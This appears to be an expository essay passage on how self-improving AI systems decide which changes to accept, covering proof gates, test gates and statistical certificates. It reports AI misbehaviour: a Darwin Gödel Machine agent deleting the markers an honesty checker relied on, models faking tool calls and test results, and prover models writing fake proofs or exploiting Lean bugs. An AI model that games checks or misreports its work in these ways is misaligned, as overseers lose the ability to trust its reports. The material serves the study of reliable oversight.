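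These ranges can be too wide because the calculation may ignore how the units are related. For example, if y is between 0 and 1, a simple calculation gives a range of −1 to 1 for y − y, which is always 0. A verifier can get better bounds by splitting the problem into cases, but the number of cases can double with each unit.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units. They showed that proving such properties is NP-complete for networks of this type, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Later tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights. An international verification competition in 2022 included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the properties to be proved covered only small changes to the image. The language model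 that edited its own weights in Fan and colleagues' experiment has 27 billion weights, almost 200 times as many as VGG-16.

Scaling up verification would not be enough to prove that such an edit is an improvement. A proof about one photograph covers only that photograph and others almost identical to it, whereas a useful edit to a language model has to help with tasks that may look very different. "Completes more household tasks" is also much harder to specify formally than "sorts this list". A system could still prove some things about the ordinary code around the model, for example that a new tool never writes outside its own folder.

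## What a proof leaves unguaranteed

Suppose a system proves that its new tool never writes outside its own folder. The proof shows that this property, the specification, follows from certain assumptions about the code and the machine. The tool could still do harm. It might delete useful files inside the folder, which the specification doesn't forbid. If the formal model of the file system leaves out links, the tool might write outside the folder through a link. The compiler might translate the tool's code incorrectly. The proof itself might be invalid, if a bug in the checker let it through.

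Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to keep their shared data consistent, and all three prototypes came with machine-checked proofs that they do so. The researchers found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three were in the verification tools, and 11 were in the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the proved parts to the network and the disk.

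Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the procedures that keep the computers consistent, and found none. In one year of bug reports from four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. The unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, so the totals aren't comparable, but the proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered. The researchers explain that a single mistake can make unverified code fail, while a verified component fails only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier also hides the mistake in the code.

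### Proving the wrong property

A network sometimes delivers the same request twice. IronFleet's code ensured that the server carried out each request only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. But a proof gate with this specification could accept the seven-line change as a simplification, and a customer's payment might then go through twice.

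Language models now write many specifications, and some of these require almost nothing of the program. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reran an earlier method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and translates it into Python. On a set of short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, a statement of what the output must be. Dafny had checked properties such as whether these programs would halt, but not whether they would return the right answer. The method's prompt includes an example without a postcondition, which may explain many of the missing postconditions.

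A gate can easily reject programs that have no postcondition, but a weak postcondition is harder to notice. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition uses a property called MaxCorrect, which only requires the result to be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

Their own system requires each component of a program to have at least one postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Some of these failures may have come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, but the researchers did not separate the causes. Of the 1,316 programs that passed the tests on the second benchmark, only 535 (41%) had specifications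 that passed further checks, including whether the postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. So even a correct program with a valid proof may have a specification that poorly describes what the program should do.

*Re:Form* (2025) analyzed 115 failures by a small language model and found 60 weak specifications and only 4 trivial ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes similar mistakes by AI agents. One specification should have required two numbers with no common factor but also accepted pairs that shared a factor. The agents were less likely to write correct specifications for harder problems.

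Language models more often write specifications that verify when they can see the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), about 61% of the specifications that models wrote from code alone passed verification on two groups of programs. On a group of complex programs, only 5 of 663 passed when the models had just the written requirements and the program's interface. But a specification derived from faulty code may describe the fault as correct behaviour, and the proof will then succeed. A proof gate therefore needs a specification that isn't derived from the candidate's code.

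### Wrong assumptions about the world and the machine

Chapar's algorithms were correct for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If a message was lost, clients of the server it was sent to might never see the update. If a message arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite a newer value.

A machine can also run out of a resource that is unlimited in the proof. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The verification did not cover how much memory the function would need.

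Verified programs also rely on a runtime, the supporting code that handles memory and files while a program runs. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a bug in Lean's runtime that affected lean-zip, a compression library with machine-checked proofs. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could make the runtime write past the end of a block of memory. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026.

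Errors in the processor itself are rarer. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. Intel estimated that this would happen in about one in 9 billion random divisions. A proof about a program that divides numbers would normally assume that the processor divides correctly. As *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out, a proof that a program is safe is about a model of how the program runs. The proof doesn't show that the real machine matches the model.

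### Getting past the checker

A proof gate can accept proofs from a source it doesn't trust, but only if the checker catches every false step. The tools around the checker must work correctly too. IronFleet's build tool parsed the verifier's output to determine whether a program had passed. If the theorem prover crashed, the tool stopped at the first message, which listed no errors, and missed the next one, which reported the crash. It could then report any program as verified, including one that asserted a contradiction. IronFleet also came with incompatible files that made the prover crash.

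Lean checks proofs with a small central program called the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with help from AI, and the kernel accepted it because of a bug. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even when people used the tool recommended for checking untrusted proofs.

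A second checker usually helps, because a false proof then has to exploit a bug in each. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, in which skybrian quotes the developers' account, describes a disproof that exploited a bug in the Lean kernel and an unrelated one in a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so using the latest versions of both checkers would have been safer than using either one alone.

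In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more bugs that let users prove a contradiction. A researcher at OpenAI had found all three using the company's internal models. At least one of the false proofs also passed nanoda. All three bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they were unlikely to affect mathematicians checking their own work. They matter much more to a self-modifying system that checks proofs from a powerful proposer, because a Gödel machine with such a bug could prove that any candidate was worth installing.

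Other false proofs have come from faults outside the kernel's reasoning. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short "proof" that Lean appeared to accept because of a fault in a text-handling function.

A proposer may find a loophole without being asked to look. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in Lean's front end, the part that prepares proofs for the kernel. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a model learned during training to write fake proofs that passed the automatic checks. Its developers repaired the checks and resumed training from an earlier point, after which the model cheated much less. AI systems learn to game test scores in the same way, but a proof checker's task is exactly defined, so developers can recognise the acceptance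 of a false proof as a bug and fix it.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Proofs about software leave out most of what worries people about powerful AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue for a "security mindset", which means designing AI systems and infrastructure to stay safe even against a hostile AI. They hope researchers can work out what a neural network has learned and rewrite it in a form that proofs can handle, which would avoid proving things about billions of unexplained weights.

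David Dalrymple proposed a similar programme in 2023 for ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* predicts that people will eventually be able to build and inspect mathematical models of the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, divides the work into three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

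Andrew Dickson doubts that such world models can be detailed enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of formal rules. Even with complete rules, a proof about a real situation would need accurate data on its initial state. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biological modelling that some proposals require is far beyond current science, partly because the function of much human genetic material is still unknown. He supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

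Defenders of formal methods reply that engineers have neglected proof because it took so much work, and that AI is greatly reducing that work. They also argue that testers who try to provoke bad behaviour can find problems but cannot show that none remain, which is a serious weakness against a capable adversary. Both points seem right, but neither answers Dickson's main objection. A better theorem prover still needs correct rules and data, and if those are wrong, its proof will be wrong about the world. Replacing exact rules with estimated probabilities doesn't help, because a bound proved from an estimate is no more reliable than the estimate.

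The defenders have a stronger case when the safety condition needs only a crude model. Suppose a robot arm is one metre long and bolted to the floor. We can easily prove that the arm can't reach a person standing three metres away, without a theory of what the robot's neural network is doing. The proof does assume that the bolts hold and that the robot doesn't throw anything. But proving that a new drug designed by an AI system won't harm anyone would require a model of human biology that doesn't exist. So proofs about the physical world are plausible for some safety conditions, but they fall far short of guaranteeing that a powerful AI system is safe.

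### When fewer assumptions carry more of the risk

In MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser considers the term "provably secure" misleading for encryption systems like Michael Rabin's. Rabin proved in 1979 that an attacker could decrypt his system's messages only if they could factor a large number. The proof doesn't show that factoring is hard, but it is still useful because it reduces the question of whether the system is secure to that one well-studied assumption.

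Even a published proof may contain a mistake. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that this limits how confident we can be in anything we prove. Machine checking helps, as Yudkowsky argued, but a checked proof cannot be more reliable than its checker.

We can support assumptions about checkers, processors and networks only by observing and testing them. A proof gate therefore moves much of the testing from the candidate changes to the assumptions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 changes, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad despite passing its tests. The chance that at least one is bad is about 63%. Now suppose the system proves every change good from the same assumptions, which have a 1% chance of being false. The chance of accepting any bad change is then at most 1%. But if the assumptions are false, many of the changes may be bad, and a proposer that learns from the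 gate's decisions may find the flaw and use it repeatedly.

This is a good trade if the assumptions are few and many people have used and tested them. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines of code. A set of tests the researchers wrote for these parts alone detected 13 of the 16 bugs. But each project had built its own shim layer, so these layers had not benefited from testing by others. The researchers recommend well-documented shim layers that different projects could reuse.

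The benefit disappears if every candidate needs a new assumption. If each of the 1,000 proofs relied on its own assumption, with an independent 0.1% chance of being false and leading to a bad change, the chance of at least one bad change would again be about 63%. The system's own actions can also make an assumption false. For example, a model of how customers respond to prices may fail once the system starts changing the prices.

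For some changes, the assumption a proof relies on is as hard to test as the change itself. A proof that Fan and colleagues' edit helps with household tasks, for example, would need an assumption about how the edited model performs on those tasks. The proof would add very little to a test that supported that assumption.

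## Generate-and-test: accepting changes on measured results

When a proof about a change would depend on test results anyway, a system can skip the proof and decide based on the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this to improve a coding agent. It rewrites the code that gives the agent's language model its tools and instructions, but doesn't change the model's weights.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

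Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent that had two tools, one to run commands and one to view a file or overwrite all of it. The system keeps an archive of the working versions it has produced, rather than a single current version, and almost any of them can be the parent of the next candidate.

Each round begins with a random choice of parent, which favours agents that score well and have few children. Let α be the share of benchmark tasks an agent solves, and n the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight in the draw is then

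1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has four such children has a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.047, so the system picks it almost half as often as the first agent. The system excludes only agents with perfect scores.

A language model (OpenAI's o1) then reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It describes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent edits its own code to carry out this request, and the edited code is the candidate.

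On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in real Python projects, the candidate first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and is among the top two in the archive, the system extends the test to 200 tasks.

The candidate enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent and whether it counts as the best agent at the end. The strict comparison comes later, when someone chooses an agent to use. The agents cannot change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.

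### Gains and costs

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. A separate run used Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full benchmark gives a better estimate of the improvement, because the system had used the 50 tasks to choose the agent.

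Many of the edits were things a human programmer might have suggested. The system added ways to view part of a file and to replace one piece of text without overwriting the rest. It also had the agent make several attempts at each task and use a language model to choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
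|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Uses the initial agent to make every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the initial agent made every modification, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. So almost two thirds of the gain did not require the agents to get better at modifying agents. The other 11 points suggest that they did get better at it, as does the share of candidates that could still edit code, which was 51% in the full system and 33% when the initial agent made the changes. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar scores, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the SWE-bench figures seem to come from single runs.

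The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Runs without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each, so the full system also had the advantage of more computation. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. If all 41 or so working candidates took that test, the testing accounted for about $14,000 of the total. On Polyglot, which the researchers ran with a cheaper model, 60 tasks cost $5.

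Some of the improvements worked well with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the initial agent solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent transferred much less well, scoring only slightly more than one point above the initial agent when either of two Claude models replaced o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues consider the improvements general, which seems fair for the SWE-bench agent but doubtful for the Polyglot one.

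### Where the search power comes from

A system with a test gate can accept an edit without a theory of why it works. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine tried different ways to give its agents a more precise editing tool. One version let the agent edit by line or by token (a short unit of text). Another replaced an exact piece of text, and worked only if that text appeared once in the file. The agent with exact replacement became the ancestor of many later improvements. A proof gate would probably have rejected both tools, since neither had a provable benefit.

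The archive also keeps agents that look like failures. The line of descent from the initial SWE-bench agent to the best one includes two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. If every change had to raise the score, the system would have discarded both and never found their descendants. A Gödel machine could in principle accept a temporary loss too, because its target theorem covers all future reward, but it would have to prove in advance that later versions would make up for the loss. The system with an archive can keep a weak agent without such a proof, because the agent uses no further computation until the system spends a round on it.

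Generate-and-test works only if the system can try candidate versions of itself without relying on them. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do. A program that controls a chemical plant could not safely run a worse version of itself for a week in the hope that it would lead to better later versions.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

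If weak agents can have strong descendants, the system may waste much of its budget by favouring high-scoring parents. Wang and colleagues tested how well an agent's score predicts the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system that also relies on an agent's own score, the correlation was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot.

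Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores an agent by its whole lineage. It takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The score is

tests passed by the agent and all its descendants / tests taken by the agent and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, but its two children pass 10 and 11. Agent B passes 24, and its two children pass 33 and 36. Together, A and its children pass 51 of 180 tests, or 28%, while B and its children pass 93 of 180, or 52%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as a parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

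The lineage score had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid a circular comparison, Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant when they calculated the lineage score. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weights, the correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51, only slightly better than SICA's 0.44, but on Polyglot it rises to 0.87.

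The Huxley-Gödel Machine also has to explore lineages with few test results. For each agent, it draws a random number from the range of success rates that the lineage's results make plausible, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The range is wide for a lineage with few tests, so a new agent sometimes gets a high draw. The system tests agents one task at a time and can return to an older agent whenever that looks more useful, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so a budget of 800 tests allows about 55 agents.

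With that budget and an initial score of 40%, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 (50.0%) for SICA. These differences could easily be due to chance. The saving in computation is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Some of this saving probably comes from running tests and modifications in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

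In a larger run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the best agent on 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that the search had not used. It solved about 83, and the initial agent solved 72. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 82 with the same language model. This is good evidence that the search found real improvements and produced an agent about as good as a careful human design.

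Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew exactly how productive each lineage would be could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that only the final agent's score matters and that the system can repeat any test under the same conditions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can only estimate a lineage's productivity from past descendants, so it has no such guarantee.

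### Later systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed procedure for suggesting improvements, which its designers wrote with coding in mind. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. They ran each method five times on two tasks unrelated to improving a coding agent. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

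The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median test score of 0 on both tasks. The new system scored 0.71 on predicting acceptances and 0.37 on the robot task. When the researchers adapted the original by hand to each task, it scored 0.59 and 0.35, and the differences from the new system were not statistically significant. So the editable procedure could replace the human adaptation, but the experiment didn't show that it was better. Part of the gain on the acceptance task came from fixing the answer format, which was the only reason the initial agent had scored 0 on it.

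The improved procedures also helped with grading mathematics, a task the agents had never worked on. Agents from these runs produced much better graders for olympiad mathematics than the initial agent did. The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) raises the question of how much the tests contribute. Its system, ELITE, never runs candidates on benchmark tasks during the search and checks only that their code has a valid structure and works. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, ELITE raised the initial agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long as ELITE.

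In this comparison, testing candidates on tasks added at most three points to a gain of more than 25. A capable language model may now suggest good changes so often that a gate has few bad ones to reject. However, the result covers one set of configurations, and it doesn't mean that a system needs no tests. Only a benchmark run at the end showed the researchers that ELITE had worked. If one of its changes had made the agent worse, the search would not have detected it.

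### Improving Google's infrastructure

AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses generate-and-test to improve algorithms. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models then suggest changes to programs from a database. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores the results, and adds only the top-ranked correct programs to the database. To maintain variety, it can divide the programs into separate populations or save the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

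According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule tasks in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. It also made an important routine in Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the routine multiplies matrices, and that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the work from running times alone, without information about the hardware.

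Gemini models suggest changes that make Gemini cheaper to train, which is a modest form of self-improvement. The figures are Google's own, and a 1% saving is far from a runaway process, but the savings come from real use and not just a benchmark.

Matrix multiplication suits a test gate unusually well because the evaluator can compare the routine's output with the right answer, and the speed it measures is almost exactly what Google wants. A coding benchmark is a much less direct measure because it uses a few hundred tasks to represent all the programming an agent might do.

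When researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, the score diverged from the goal, and the test worked well only after people had repaired it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one large run that tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers typically did a small run first, found that results on held-out data lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising, and worked out why before starting a larger run. They also repeated each evaluation with several random seeds to reduce the effect of chance.

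### Faked logs and missing markers

Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote fake tool calls and results when its input was very long. In one log, it wrote out a command to run six tests and a report that all six had passed in 0.001 seconds, but it had not run anything. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent later mistook such logs for evidence that its code had been tested. The fake results could not raise the agent's SWE-bench score, because the benchmark runs its own tests on the finished code. The researchers tried to get the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this fault in the agent.

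To do this, they needed a score for honest tool use. The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever it ran a tool. If the markers also appeared in text the language model wrote, the model must have been imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points. The system ran for 150 rounds.

One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with genuine improvements. Its line of descent had tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Another agent scored 2 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector no longer had any markers to find.

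The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents and report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they did not. But hiding the functions could not solve the problem, because the functions read a log that the candidate's own code produced. A trusted checker needs to collect its own evidence. For example, a separate program could have recorded each tool call in a log that the agent could not change.

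The researchers caught the cheating because the archive records every change, so they could read what the agent had edited. This safeguard is useful for 150 candidates, but people could not read millions of changes as carefully.

### When the benchmark is wrong

A bad candidate can pass faulty tests without tampering with the evidence. *SpecBench* (2026) warns that a single edit by a coding agent can pass its unit tests (small tests of individual parts of a program) while violating the intended specification. Tests can also be too strict. For example, a test that requires a function name the task description never mentions will reject correct solutions that use another name.

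Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 10 of them have this fault. The incumbent solves 60 of the other 90 but never guesses the required names, so its score is 60. A candidate solves only 57 of the 90, but it guesses the names in 6 of the faulty tasks and scores 63. A gate that compares total scores would accept the candidate, even though it is worse at programming. With accurate tests, the gate would reject it.

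A language model may be able to guess such names because it has seen the project's code or the benchmark's solutions in training. Zhang and colleagues also used Polyglot, partly because they thought SWE-bench was likely to be in current models' training data. Wang and colleagues tested their best agent on SWE-bench-Live, which has more recent tasks. It solved 27.0%, compared with 24.7% for the previous best on the leaderboard.

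Answers can leak more directly in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the model that suggests improvements can read the hidden tests for the task that the parent agent failed. It could therefore suggest building the solution into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues prompted the model to suggest only general improvements. They also inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign that the system had memorised particular tests.

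Even after an evaluator detects cheating, the score depends on how they count it. Suppose a candidate passes 60 of 100 tasks, but 15 of those passes came from exploiting the tests. Its score is 60% if the cheating counts as success and 45% if it counts as failure. If the evaluator drops the 15 tasks, the score is 45 out of 85, or 53%. An incumbent that scores 50% without cheating would keep its place only if the candidate's cheating counts as failure.

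For a self-modifying system, counting cheating as failure is probably the best rule. It can underrate an agent that would have solved some of the tasks honestly, but dropping those tasks from the score would let the system keep trying to cheat with little penalty. All of these rules depend on detecting the cheating.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that changes its evaluators along with its agents. The paper points out that agents can learn to exploit a fixed benchmark, and that scores may get so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes good agents from better ones. The system replaces an evaluator only if the new one does well against reliable results that do not depend on any evaluator. This could keep the tests useful for longer, but the system still needs a source of reliable results, and finding one is the hardest part for many goals.

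### Five accepted updates that make a system worse

A series of accepted changes can make a system worse even when every test is correct and nobody cheats. Moser and colleagues prove this with a benchmark that has a time limit. The true score counts all the tasks a program eventually gets right, while the measured score counts only those it gets right within the limit.

Take a benchmark of 10 tasks. The initial program gets all 10 right, but it needs slightly too long for each one, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes one task fast and causes the program to fail on another:

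| Updates accepted | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that compares measured scores accepts all five updates, and its measurements are accurate. The measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. The gate cannot detect the loss because it counts both slow right answers and wrong answers as failures.

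Moser and colleagues constructed these programs to prove a point, but a milder version of the same problem could easily happen in practice. Suppose an edit makes a coding agent give up on any problem it can't solve quickly. On a benchmark with a short time limit, this doesn't lower the agent's score, because it was already failing the problems that need longer. If the edit also helps with a few easy problems, the gate accepts it. Someone who uses the agent without a time limit will then find that it no longer solves the hard problems.

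They suggest keeping the short limit for routine tests and periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer one. In the example, a slightly longer limit would show that the initial program solves 10 tasks and the latest version only 5. The system can then go back to the initial program if it has kept a copy, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does in its archive. If it used the longer limit for every test, it would reject the first update, which lowers the true score from 10 to 9.

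Raising the time limit from 10 minutes to 10 hours per task could make a full evaluation take up to 60 times as long. Running one long evaluation after every 60 routine ones could therefore double the total testing time, and the system might accept several harmful updates before the next long evaluation.

No fixed time limit solves the problem completely, because for any longer limit one can construct a similar series of programs whose slow answers arrive just after it. A proposer might also learn when the long tests take place and adapt its changes to them. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly the true score could fall in that case. A longer limit also doesn't fix a test that requires the wrong function name, or cover abilities that the benchmark never tests.

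## Statistical certificates: tests with a bound on error

A test gate can accept useless changes even when its benchmark measures exactly the right thing, because scores vary by chance. Suppose the incumbent and a candidate each have a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks. A gate that keeps whichever scores higher would accept the candidate about 46% of the time, even though it is no better than the incumbent. A statistical certificate is test evidence strong enough to limit the probability of this mistake.

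### Noise and reused tasks

Reusing tasks makes the problem worse. If a system tries hundreds of candidates on the same 60 tasks, a few will happen to suit those tasks, and the gate will accept them. A proposer that can see which tasks failed may also write edits that help with those tasks and no others. *PACE* compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes whichever look significant. A larger set of tasks helps only for a while, because halving the noise takes four times as many tasks and the number of comparisons keeps growing.

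The same paper measures the damage on language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Another model proposed edits to their prompts, and the gate compared scores on 40 school mathematics problems. In runs with no real improvement to find, a gate that kept whatever scored higher accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On 120 separate problems, 72% to 100% of these changes were not improvements. The smallest model ended up 4.9 points less accurate. The largest lost no accuracy, but the effort was wasted.

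### Comparing both versions on the same tasks

Some tasks are easier than others, so a candidate that happens to get the easy ones will look better than it is. A paired comparison avoids this by running both versions on the same tasks. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, both versions solve 60, both fail 25, the candidate alone solves 10, and the incumbent alone solves 5. Only the 15 tasks on which they differ help decide which version is better.

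The null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. If that is true, the candidate has at most an even chance of winning each of the 15 tasks, and at most about a 15% chance of winning 10 or more. A five-point lead on 100 tasks is therefore weak evidence, and a gate that allows only a 5% chance of a wrong acceptance should keep the incumbent.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

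The coin calculation assumes that the number of tasks was fixed in advance. If the gate checks after every task and stops as soon as the result looks good, it is more likely to accept a change because of luck. It can avoid this by using e-values, which measure evidence as the winnings from a series of bets.

The gate starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. Each time the two versions differ on a task, it stakes half its money on the candidate. A win multiplies its money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, so the expected amount is at most $1 whenever the gate stops. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gate that stopped at $20 would have more than $1 on average.

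A gate that accepts a candidate once bets on it have turned $1 into $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting one that is no better. Ten wins and five losses turn $1 into about $1.80, well short of $20. Eight wins in a row would turn $1 into $25.63, which is enough.

If a candidate wins 60% of the tasks on which the versions differ, it is clearly better, but a gate that stakes half its money each time will still lose money in the long run. With smaller stakes, the gate can detect smaller improvements, but it takes longer. The gate can also divide its starting money among several stake sizes, as long as it fixes them before it sees the results.

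In runs with one large planted improvement, the betting gate in *PACE* accepted that improvement and nothing else. Accepting every change that scored higher led to about three accepted changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those were not improvements. The gate also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. With a smaller planted improvement, worth about 18 points, the gate gained only 14 points. Each setting had at most five runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

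### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The guarantee in *PACE* covers one candidate at a time. A system that tests 100 useless candidates at 5% each may accept about five of them. Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine instead has an error budget for the whole run and gives each test a share. With a total of 5%, test k can receive

α_k = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)].

The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are. If the gate uses the betting test, the winnings it requires rise from $40 at the first test to $2,200 at the tenth.

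Each change goes through these steps:

1. The system generates candidates and can screen them on development data.
2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the score, the method of drawing tasks and the test.
3. It numbers the test and reserves the test's share of the error budget before seeing any results.
4. It collects fresh paired results. If they pass the test, it commits, making the candidate the new incumbent. Otherwise it retains the old one.
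5. It records the outcome and continues from the version now running.

Each test uses up its share of the error budget even if it fails or stops halfway. Otherwise, the system could abandon tests that began badly and try again until one passed by luck. Candidates must also be unable to edit the evaluator or the budget record.

The certificate covers only what the system froze. A test of one trained neural network, for example, does not show that its training method would produce a better network next time.

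### What the theorem guarantees

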